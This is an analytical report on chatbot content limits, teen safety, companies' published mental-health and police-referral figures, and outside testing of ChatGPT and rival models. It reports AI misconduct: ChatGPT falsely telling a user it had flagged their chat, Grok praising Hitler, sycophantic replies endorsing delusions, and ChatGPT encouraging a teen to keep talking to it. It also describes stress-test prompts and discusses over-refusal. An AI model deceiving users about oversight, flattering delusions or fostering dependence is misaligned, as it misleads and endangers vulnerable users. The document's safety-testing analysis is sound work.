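OpenAI moved towards looser limits in February 2025. Under its revised Model Spec, models were to engage with sensitive subjects instead of defaulting to extreme caution, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. But changing a written policy doesn't immediately change a model. *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a user's post on OpenAI's own forum in late 2025, complained that ChatGPT still claimed it would never allow explicit content, although Altman, the chief executive, had announced that it would. A model's statements about its maker's plans are unreliable, but the contradiction understandably annoyed the user.

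### The case for treating adults like adults

Altman defended adult mode by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the mode to R-rated films. The comparison is rather glib, but it rests on a serious argument.

Erotica is legal for adults and widely sold in most countries where ChatGPT operates. If one publisher declines to print it, readers can turn to many others. A chatbot with nearly a billion users has much more influence over what people can conveniently read and write, so its maker's private rules come closer to public censorship. OpenAI made a version of this argument in March 2026, while defending user freedom in general, not erotica. It wrote that models which obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

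A practical argument for looser limits is that a rule meant to protect a vulnerable minority restricts everyone else and may not protect the minority either. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses can switch to a companion app with weaker filters, where nobody is watching for signs of distress. Demand for such services seems to be growing. Fortune (2025) cited a study by the investment firm Ark Invest in which adult AI platforms took 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans had dominated, up from 1.5% a year earlier. On this view, a large company with a reputation to lose is the safest supplier available.

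The council's objection is strongest against the comparison with films. Unlike a film, a chatbot can reply to one particular person, remember what they confided last week, and adapt to keep their attention. Adults can choose freely only if they have some idea of what they are choosing, and nobody, including OpenAI, knew much about what months of erotic conversation with a chatbot would do. The principle of adult choice also doesn't address minors. Mark Cuban, an American investor, predicted in October 2025 that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT because OpenAI could not control access well enough, so even a company that accepted the case for adults had a commercial reason to hesitate.

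Neither side is persuasive, then, when it insists on all or nothing. An adult who wants an explicit short story and an adult who wants a chatbot to be their lover are asking for different things, and most of the council's worry about dependence applies to the second. OpenAI could in principle allow explicit stories and refuse romantic relationships, though its models would have to tell them apart over a long conversation.

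### Political pressure

The US government added a political form of this pressure on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not building in partisan judgements. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, citing altered images of historical figures as an example. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

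The order covers only what the government buys, and it advises against regulating models in the private market. But companies often build government and consumer products on the same models. They also had a lot of money at stake, since that same month the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October, and Anthropic followed in November. The order may have encouraged this work, although both companies had been studying bias before it.

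It can't explain OpenAI's turn towards "intellectual freedom", which came five months earlier. Political criticism of chatbots was already widespread by then, and Trump had just returned to office, so OpenAI may have been anticipating such pressure. It may also simply have agreed with users who were tired of being lectured, and the change would look the same in either case.

Some of the order's demands are uncontroversial, such as that chatbots describe history accurately. It is harder to settle who decides what counts as neutral. A company that fears losing a contract could make its chatbot evasive on race or gender, a new form of over-refusal, or remove a safeguard because it sounds progressive.

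xAI showed in the same month how quickly loosening can go wrong. It had promoted Grok as the alternative to "woke" chatbots, and in early July its published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction. It later blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Grok had spent that day as one of the most criticised chatbots in the world, yet xAI received its Pentagon contract within a week, so the commercial penalty for this scandal was evidently limited.

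### Does reputation protect users?

Reputation pushes companies to tighten limits, up to a point. Character.AI stopped offering its main product to minors, Meta withdrew its characters from teenagers, and OpenAI abandoned adult mode, a feature its chief executive had personally announced. These decisions probably all reduced usage, which suggests that companies respond to more than usage figures. The OpenAI case is the most encouraging, because investors learned from a rival's scandal before OpenAI had one of its own.

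Reputation works best against harm that people can see and describe in a headline. A newspaper can print a screenshot of a chatbot's sexual message to a 13-year-old, but it has nothing similar to print when a chatbot makes a million people slightly too sure they were right in a quarrel, which is closer to what Cheng and colleagues found. The April 2025 GPT-4o update became a scandal partly because its flattery was ridiculous. If OpenAI had released a version that misled people just as much in a more sober tone, perhaps nobody would have complained.

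A company worried about its reputation may also choose the limit that is easiest to defend. When Meta decided that its chatbots should stop discussing eating disorders with teenagers and direct them to expert help, it removed the risk of a harmful reply. A teenager who has told nobody else may follow the referral, or may close the app and still tell nobody. Meta has not published evidence on which happens more often. The referral protects the company either way, so concern for its reputation gives it little reason to study the question.

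A company can also get credit for a limit that doesn't work. In December 2025 OpenAI adopted principles for under-18s that begin with putting teen safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals". In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content. Early in October, seven weeks after the announcement, tests by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that some of the promised guardrails were not working (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

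In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) called the teen version an admission that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. He is right that OpenAI can switch some behaviour off. For instance, the teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, and most adults would probably lose little under the same rule. But many of the other limits would stop adults from doing things they have good reason to do, such as writing a violent novel, so leaving those limits out of the adult version does not prove that OpenAI is cynical.

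Restraint by one company may also move the harm elsewhere. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios she expected OpenAI's retreat to leave erotic chatbots to smaller, more entrepreneurial firms. Character.AI began in a similar way. Its founders left Google after the company held back their chatbot, and one of them, Noam Shazeer, said in 2023 that large companies saw too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. Google's concern for its reputation kept it from releasing the chatbot, but two years later teenagers were using something like it from a start-up with a much smaller brand to protect.

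## What do companies' own safety figures show?

A company worried about its reputation has a reason to publish figures that show its chatbot becoming safer. OpenAI published its best-known figures on 27 October 2025, 13 days after Sam Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of distress and how much ChatGPT's replies to them had improved. Ten months later, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still cited one of the estimates.

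### Counting people in distress

OpenAI gave its estimates as shares of weekly users and of messages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares of users into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
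| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added to give a total of three million people. For suicide, OpenAI counted users whose conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. It gave no figure for users who showed only implicit signs, and they may outnumber the users it counted.

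OpenAI's figures estimate how many people showed certain signs, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Platformer noted that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users. An Observer investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *AI Psychosis* (2026), opened by claiming that chatbot dependence was reportedly affecting hundreds of thousands of people a week and leading to breakdown and death. OpenAI's figures cannot establish that chatbot dependence led to breakdown and death.

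OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to sort conversations. Its post described the categories but did not include the guides. According to the Observer investigation, members of OpenAI's own well-being council did not know how it had reached the psychosis figure, and one called parts of the process "opaque".

The number of people affected also depends on ChatGPT's growth. If the rate of possible psychosis or mania fell by a fifth, to 0.056%, while weekly users grew to a billion, OpenAI could truthfully report an improvement, but the number of possible cases would remain 560,000 a week.

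### When most alarms are false

OpenAI warned in a footnote that its system flags some conversations wrongly. It accepted some false alarms to get useful recall, which is the share of real cases that the system finds. It did not publish the system's recall or its precision, which is the share of flags that are real cases.

A hypothetical example shows why detection errors matter. Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

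| | True cases flagged | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 real cases | 630 | 999 | about 1,630 |
| 350 real cases | 315 | 1,000 | about 1,315 |

In the first row, about 61% of the flags are false alarms, although the detector flags only one healthy user in a thousand. In the second row, the number of people in distress halves, but flags fall by only 19%. Flags would also fall by 12% if the company retuned the detector to flag 0.08% of healthy users instead of 0.1%, even though the same 700 people would still be in distress.

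A company that knows its detector's errors can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers in the first row, this gives 0.07%, as it should. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The same 1,630 flags would imply a true rate of about 0.126% if the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, and 0.014% if it were 0.15%. OpenAI did not say whether its 0.07% was the raw share of flagged users or a corrected estimate, but it called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially.

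### How much better were the replies?

OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT now gave undesired replies, meaning those that do not fully comply with the company's guides, 65% to 80% less often. This figure came from real traffic, and OpenAI published two other kinds of result alongside it.

| Subject | Fall in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Compliant replies in automated tests, August and October |
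|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for real traffic. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Without the starting rate, outsiders cannot work out how many of the 560,000 people received a bad reply.

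Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with older ones by reviewing more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found a smaller improvement over GPT-4o than OpenAI's headline figure shows over August's GPT-5. One would expect the opposite, because outside experts had already judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. The clinicians may have had harder conversations to judge. The model may also have learned to follow OpenAI's guides better than it satisfies psychiatrists, because OpenAI used the guides both to teach the model and to track its performance.

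The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. How good that is depends on the share of replies they approved, which OpenAI didn't publish. Two people who each approve 80% of replies at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so 74% would be only slightly better than chance. If each approves half, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% is respectable. Still, random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between two models than to create one, so the clinicians' results are probably the most trustworthy of the three. But OpenAI didn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, and the clinicians came from the company's own network, some of whose members had written ideal replies for it.

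Results from the automated tests are hard to compare over time. In its system card addendum of the same date, OpenAI warned that the tests might change. The August version of GPT-5 Instant failed 49.3% of the emotional reliance tests in that document, but 31.2% in the addendum for GPT-5.1, published 16 days later. The model was presumably the same, so the test or its grading had probably changed. OpenAI reran the older models alongside the new one, so scores can be compared fairly within each document but not between the two.

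To its credit, OpenAI also reported less favorable results in the addendum. On a quiz of short factual questions, the updated model gave false answers 52% of the time, up from 49%.

### More than 200 police referrals

A year later, OpenAI published a figure with much less explanation. On 30 October 2026, it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company had not named the countries or agencies involved, reported how many referrals led to arrests, or given an earlier quarter's figure for comparison.

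OpenAI had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year in earlier years, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Some staff wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is a rate of 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier figure.

Threats may not have risen as much as this increase suggests, since ChatGPT had more users and OpenAI may have improved its detection or become readier to call the police. The last explanation is especially plausible. In June 2025 a user in Canada described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reported that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police, but management decided against it. OpenAI saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to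 others" and only blocked the account. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, kept a similar standard. But according to Rijo, it described criteria flexible enough to be met even if a user does not state a target, a means and a time. OpenAI may therefore be interpreting much the same wording more broadly.

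The company also wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". As evidence, it linked to two news reports, one about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. Police held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but this has not yet been confirmed.

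The same announcement included several tighter limits. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, and Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that some of the limits apply to users of all ages. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Chen (2026) noted in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even if a question "appears harmless".

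These limits will produce new counts that are easy to misread. If ChatGPT ends twice as many chats next year, it may have stopped more dangerous users or more harmless ones, such as crime novelists. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with "relevant data" to support its findings. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo found no commitment to publish particular figures, such as referrals by country or the error rate of age prediction.

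OpenAI could explain its police referrals as clearly as it explains its reports of child abuse material. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives half-yearly totals, including 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material between January and June 2026. In an earlier report on the subject, OpenAI explained that it may submit several reports about one user or one image, and that its total includes supplementary reports, so readers know not to treat the total as a number of offenders.

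### What the reviewers don't see

A referral starts with an automated flag. OpenAI said in August 2025 that flagged conversations go to "a small team" that can ban accounts. The few people who did this work faced millions of messages and fell behind, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

If that is right, the number of referrals partly measures how many people OpenAI employs to read chats. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 conversations a week, and the team has time to read 2,000 and refers 1% of those, or 20. If the company doubles the team, referrals rise to 40, even though users are no more dangerous. A company could therefore lower its figure by hiring fewer reviewers.

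The total also leaves out conversations that the team read but did not refer. The Tumbler Ridge suspect would have appeared in a count of blocked accounts but not in a count of referrals. To judge the threshold, an outsider would need both counts and some idea of what happened to the people in each.

Other conversations never reach a reviewer. In May 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that signs of danger can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary talk. Sophie Rottenberg, an American who died by suicide in February 2025, had told no one but ChatGPT how badly she was suffering. Her family learned of it months later, when a friend found a conversation nearly 1,800 pages long on her laptop. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI was not yet looking for such distress. It therefore has no count from spring 2025.

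A count of warnings sent can also miss failures. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that an outside test at about the same time found that ChatGPT's alerts about suicidal teenagers had not reached parents.

### What rivals publish

OpenAI's competitors publish some figures on sycophancy and distress, but few that a reader can compare.

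Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of the four. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. It had also released Petri, a tool it uses to test for sycophancy, so that others could run similar tests on any company's model. Earlier that year it had estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship. That figure counts conversations by topic, though, and most people who ask for advice are not in danger.

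xAI put a sycophancy score in its report on Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The score was 0.19 when the model reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it did not, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4, where higher is worse. The company deserves some credit for publishing a number that had got worse. But the test was about whether a model gives in to a user's mistaken answer, which has little to do with how Grok treats someone who is losing touch with reality. When a doctoral researcher tested that, Grok 4.1 did worst of five models, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

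Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, gave percentage changes from the previous model in rule-breaking replies, tone and unjustified refusals. It did not give the underlying rates, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's 65% figure. The main measures for Meta's characters did not include sycophancy.

None of the four is known for an estimate like OpenAI's 0.07%, and they have a commercial reason to avoid one. OpenAI's estimate led to headlines about half a million users with signs of psychosis. Its rivals presumably have distressed users too, but a company that doesn't count them avoids such headlines. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that ChatGPT is the most dangerous chatbot just because OpenAI has disclosed the most.

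### What would make a figure checkable

An outsider would need five things to check a company's figure properly:

- **Definitions.** The company should publish the guide it used to sort conversations, with borderline examples, so that another team could sort the same conversations and compare results.
- **Denominators.** A count of referrals or ended chats means little without the number of users and conversations the company searched, and the number its staff read.
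- **Error rates.** The company should publish precision and recall, with a margin of error for each.
- **Trends.** It should report the same measure at regular intervals. When it changes the detector, it should run the old and new versions on the same period.
- **Open tests.** Outsiders should have the test prompts and grading instructions. The company or an independent group should keep some prompts secret, because a company could train its model on the published ones.

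Error rates are the hardest figures for companies to supply. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because clinicians can read a random sample of flagged conversations. With a sample of 600, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Measuring recall requires finding the cases that the detector missed. In the earlier example, it missed 70 people among some 998,000 unflagged users, so reviewers would have to read the chats of about 14,000 users, on average, to find each one. That would be expensive and very intrusive. Companies can reduce the work by sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag, but they may then overlook people whose distress looks very different from what the detector was built to recognize.

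Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, criticized the company's October 2025 figures in a New York Times essay published the day after their release. He wrote that people deserved more than a company's word and told OpenAI to "prove it". He objected that it had given no rates from earlier months, which would have shown whether the problem was shrinking.

Adler had already studied the full chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had drawn into a delusion lasting about three weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. No prevalence figure would have revealed that fault, although one man's chats can't show how often it happens.

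Opening more chats to researchers raises privacy concerns. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and most never agreed to let a researcher read them. OpenAI cited privacy when it resisted the New York Times's attempt to obtain users' chats in a lawsuit. It prepared to remove names, passwords and other identifying details, and wanted the newspaper to view the chats only in a secure environment. Even without a name, the combination of a person's illness, job and divorce can be enough to identify them.

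OpenAI's own practice weakens its privacy objection but doesn't refute it. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that, according to leaked documents, people were already reading users' prompts, some highly personal, to improve the company's models. Users have therefore lost some privacy for a better product, and safety research seems no worse a reason. But Cox had also seen real prompts himself, so the leak supports OpenAI's fear that private chats will spread as more people handle them.

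Consent would avoid much of this difficulty. Brooks and other users who have recovered could choose to share their chats. Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died, according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Because those users cannot consent and their chats may contain other people's secrets, families would need a say and researchers would need strict rules. Chats from volunteers and bereaved families would also be an unrepresentative sample.

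Privacy is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to withhold its definitions, denominators, error rates and past trends, which it could publish without releasing any conversations.

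## What can outsiders learn by testing the product?

Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, pose as a troubled teenager and record the replies. Outsiders who do this rely less on the company's claims, because they choose the questions and read the answers themselves. But testers have reached opposite conclusions about the same chatbot, partly because they asked it different questions.

### Was GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o?

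Two groups found progress in autumn 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI simulated mental health crises and found the new model significantly improved, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab. It found that they handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before, but still judged all four unsafe for teenagers who wanted mental health support.

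The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) got a less favourable result when it sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's replies and 63 of GPT-5's to be harmful, according to pslhub, a patient-safety website.

The choice of prompts explains part of the disagreement. One CCDH prompt asked for a fictional suicide note to parents, which GPT-4o refused to write and GPT-5 wrote. That tests whether a chatbot will produce dangerous material on request, while a simulated crisis tests whether it detects that someone is in trouble. GPT-5 could plausibly have become better at detecting distress but worse at refusing requests, because OpenAI had trained it to give as much help as its policy allows. The CCDH blamed this "safe-completion" approach, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses,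 NGO's research says* (2025).

Test results also depend on how testers score the replies. A tester who counts any dangerous detail as harmful will fail a partial answer, even if it comes with good advice. But a psychiatrist who asks whether the reply would help the person might prefer that answer to a bare refusal. The alarming figure in Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* is based on a third criterion, whether GPT-5 encouraged users to carry on the conversation.

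The gap of 11 replies is also small enough that chance might explain it. Chance is an unlikely explanation if GPT-5 did worse on 11 prompts and better on none, but it could easily produce the same gap if GPT-5 did worse on 30 and better on 19.

Testers who use only separate prompts also miss any decline over a long chat. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer, more realistic conversations. The chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", the small signs of trouble that a teenager may scatter through a chat.

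Finally, the testers may not have used the same GPT-5. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, 11 days before the CCDH published its results, so the CCDH probably tested the August version. The October version did far better in OpenAI's own mental health tests, so someone who tested "GPT-5" in November may have used a very different product.

### An "unacceptable risk"

A year later, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Its testers ran a set of prompts in July and early August, before OpenAI launched the teen version, and repeated them on similar accounts afterwards, for a total of more than 4,000. The set included 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, so nobody could change the standard after seeing the replies.

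In tests, ChatGPT refused sexual role play, generally gave no methods of self-harm, and offered crisis advice that clinicians often found sound. But Common Sense Media found failures in crisis referrals, parental alerts, friend-like talk, homework and age prediction.

The table covers the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
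| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, up from 23% before it. That is a serious shortfall, but the three-point increase amounts to only about six prompts. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss as chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression, though it rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about substance use.

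It is less clear that teen mode caused the changes. OpenAI also released new default models in August, and replies became about half as long, which leaves less room for a phone number. Common Sense Media acknowledged that it could not separate the effects of the teen settings from those of a change in the underlying model.

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources being displayed to under-18s over the period. Both claims could be true. If more teenagers used ChatGPT or discussed a crisis, the number of hotline displays could rise while the share of suitable replies fell.

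The testers and OpenAI disagreed most sharply over parental alerts. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, yet no alert arrived. OpenAI objected that a new link takes several hours to become active, so most tests may have ended too early. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts.

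OpenAI's objection weakens the test, because silence from several accounts is less persuasive than silence from a dozen. But OpenAI added a mention of the roughly three-hour delay to its help page only after reviewing the assessment, so parents had little chance of knowing about it.

The testers did receive four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks, and inferred that alerts depend on a history of crisis talk. That is plausible, but the account that received alerts after the launch was also paid, while the new accounts were free. The testers used too few accounts to establish which difference mattered.

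The testers also ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up. ChatGPT still talked like a friend, despite OpenAI's rule against starting such talk with minors. When testers wrote that their other friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the launch. It had largely dropped its follow-up questions but still ended crisis replies with offers of further help.

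A tester posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two replies from a "new version" the user preferred. OpenAI had used such choices to train GPT-4o, so a teenager in crisis could have given product feedback. On the day of the assessment, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about whether it judges the teen version by conversation length or session time.

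The homework failure partly reflects a disagreement about what OpenAI should have built. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. Teenagers can leave this mode by deleting "@study" from a message, and when testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI told Fried that it had made the feature flexible on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts. The choice is defensible, but a parent who sets a schedule may reasonably expect it to hold.

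To test age prediction, the testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote like middle-school pupils. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when they said they were 13. OpenAI replied that age prediction needs several kinds of signal and can take up to two weeks, and that some weaker protections apply in the meantime. The test shows that a child who states their age may spend a week without the full teen protections, but seven days is too short to prove that the system fails.

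Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This could have tempted it to be lenient, but its verdict was not. OpenAI saw a draft and could suggest factual corrections, but had no say over the rating.

### Sycophancy and delusion over many turns

Academic researchers have built benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can run on many models, to cover the long conversations that simple prompt lists miss. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a user who adapts to the chatbot's answers over five messages. In one scenario, an employee anxious about a performance review presses the chatbot to justify manipulating data from an A/B test.

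The researchers scored sycophancy separately from warmth, because a chatbot can acknowledge someone's anxiety without approving of the fraud. They tested eight widely used models on 500 scenarios. Under sustained pressure, the models either gave in or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and paternalistic. A company that looked only at a sycophancy score could mistake coldness for success, which may be relevant to the complaints about GPT-5. But the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that another model had failed, so the failure rates should be higher than in ordinary use.

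*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers showed each model part of a conversation, ending with a user message, and asked it to write the next reply. Another model then judged whether the reply contained any of 16 kinds of behaviour, including delusional ones, such as endorsing a false belief, and relational ones, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user.

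| Source of the replies | Delusional | Relational | Made harm easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chats, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o's new replies were much better than those in the original chats, even though it had written most of those too. The researchers had picked passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better. GPT-5.4 should therefore be compared with GPT-4o's results in the second row, and it still did much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 models came too late for the test.

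Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest sycophancy rate at 9.9%. But a low sycophancy rate doesn't make a chatbot safe for someone in danger. Qwen3.5-9B discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

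When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. However, another chatbot had already helped to derail each conversation, so the test measures how well a model recovers from such a conversation rather than how often it would have started one.

### Why testing from outside is hard

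Most academic tests, including Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models, use the developer interface, through which programmers send prompts straight to a model. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they leave out the app's instructions, memory, age rules and filters. In a 2025 test, the CCDH sent prompts through this interface and judged 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*. That rate is for the model without the app, so a teenager using the app might have seen more or fewer harmful replies. Testers can check the difference by sending the same prompts to the app and the developer interface. Kirgis and colleagues did this by hand for ChatGPT, according to Moore and colleagues.

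The app can change without notice. Developers can often request a dated version of a model, but ordinary users get whichever version the company is serving that day. Two users may get different versions because of an A/B test. The tester who saw a prompt in ChatGPT to compare replies was evidently in one.

ChatGPT's memory also complicates testing. Common Sense Media left it on, as most teenagers presumably do, but the testers ran hundreds of crisis prompts on the same account, so ChatGPT could draw on a history that no real teenager has. A new account avoids this problem but lacks months of ordinary chats about homework and games. The age on the account also determines which protections apply, although the testers noticed no difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

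Long conversations are expensive to test because a model normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If the user and the chatbot take turns, the model reads one message before its first reply, three before its second and five before its third. For n replies, the total is

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

The model processes the whole conversation again for each reply, so a conversation with 10 replies requires it to process 100 messages in total, and one with 200 replies requires 40,000. Companies can reduce the cost by storing some earlier computation, but a three-week conversation is still far more expensive to reproduce than a quick question, so many testers use shorter conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for example, used 16 cases of 12 turns each to test how models respond to growing delusions.

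Testers then have to score thousands of replies, and they often use another model as the judge. The judge that Moore and colleagues used matched human ratings 77.9% of the time. Its kappa was 0.57, meaning it got 57% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. The researchers had set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, so the bad replies it missed probably outnumbered the false alarms. Human scorers also disagree, and Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its own agreed.

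Terms of use can also limit testing. Companies commonly forbid users to collect replies automatically or try to get around safeguards, and they can close a tester's account. A researcher who obeys the terms may have to type prompts by hand or use the developer interface, which again means testing something other than the app.

Pulipaka and colleagues released all their scenarios, which lets others check the work but also lets companies train their models to pass the test. Chatbots have improved on explicit suicide prompts but not on subtler signs. This could be because companies concentrated on well-known tests or because explicit prompts are easier, so it isn't evidence that anyone cheated.

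### A better test

A sound test would rerun a fixed set of prompts every month or so on real accounts, some new and some with a history of ordinary use. To separate the effects of teen mode from those of a model update, testers could run the same prompts on teen and adult accounts on the same days. If hotline referrals fell on both, the model update would be the more likely cause, but if they fell only on teen accounts, the teen settings would be.

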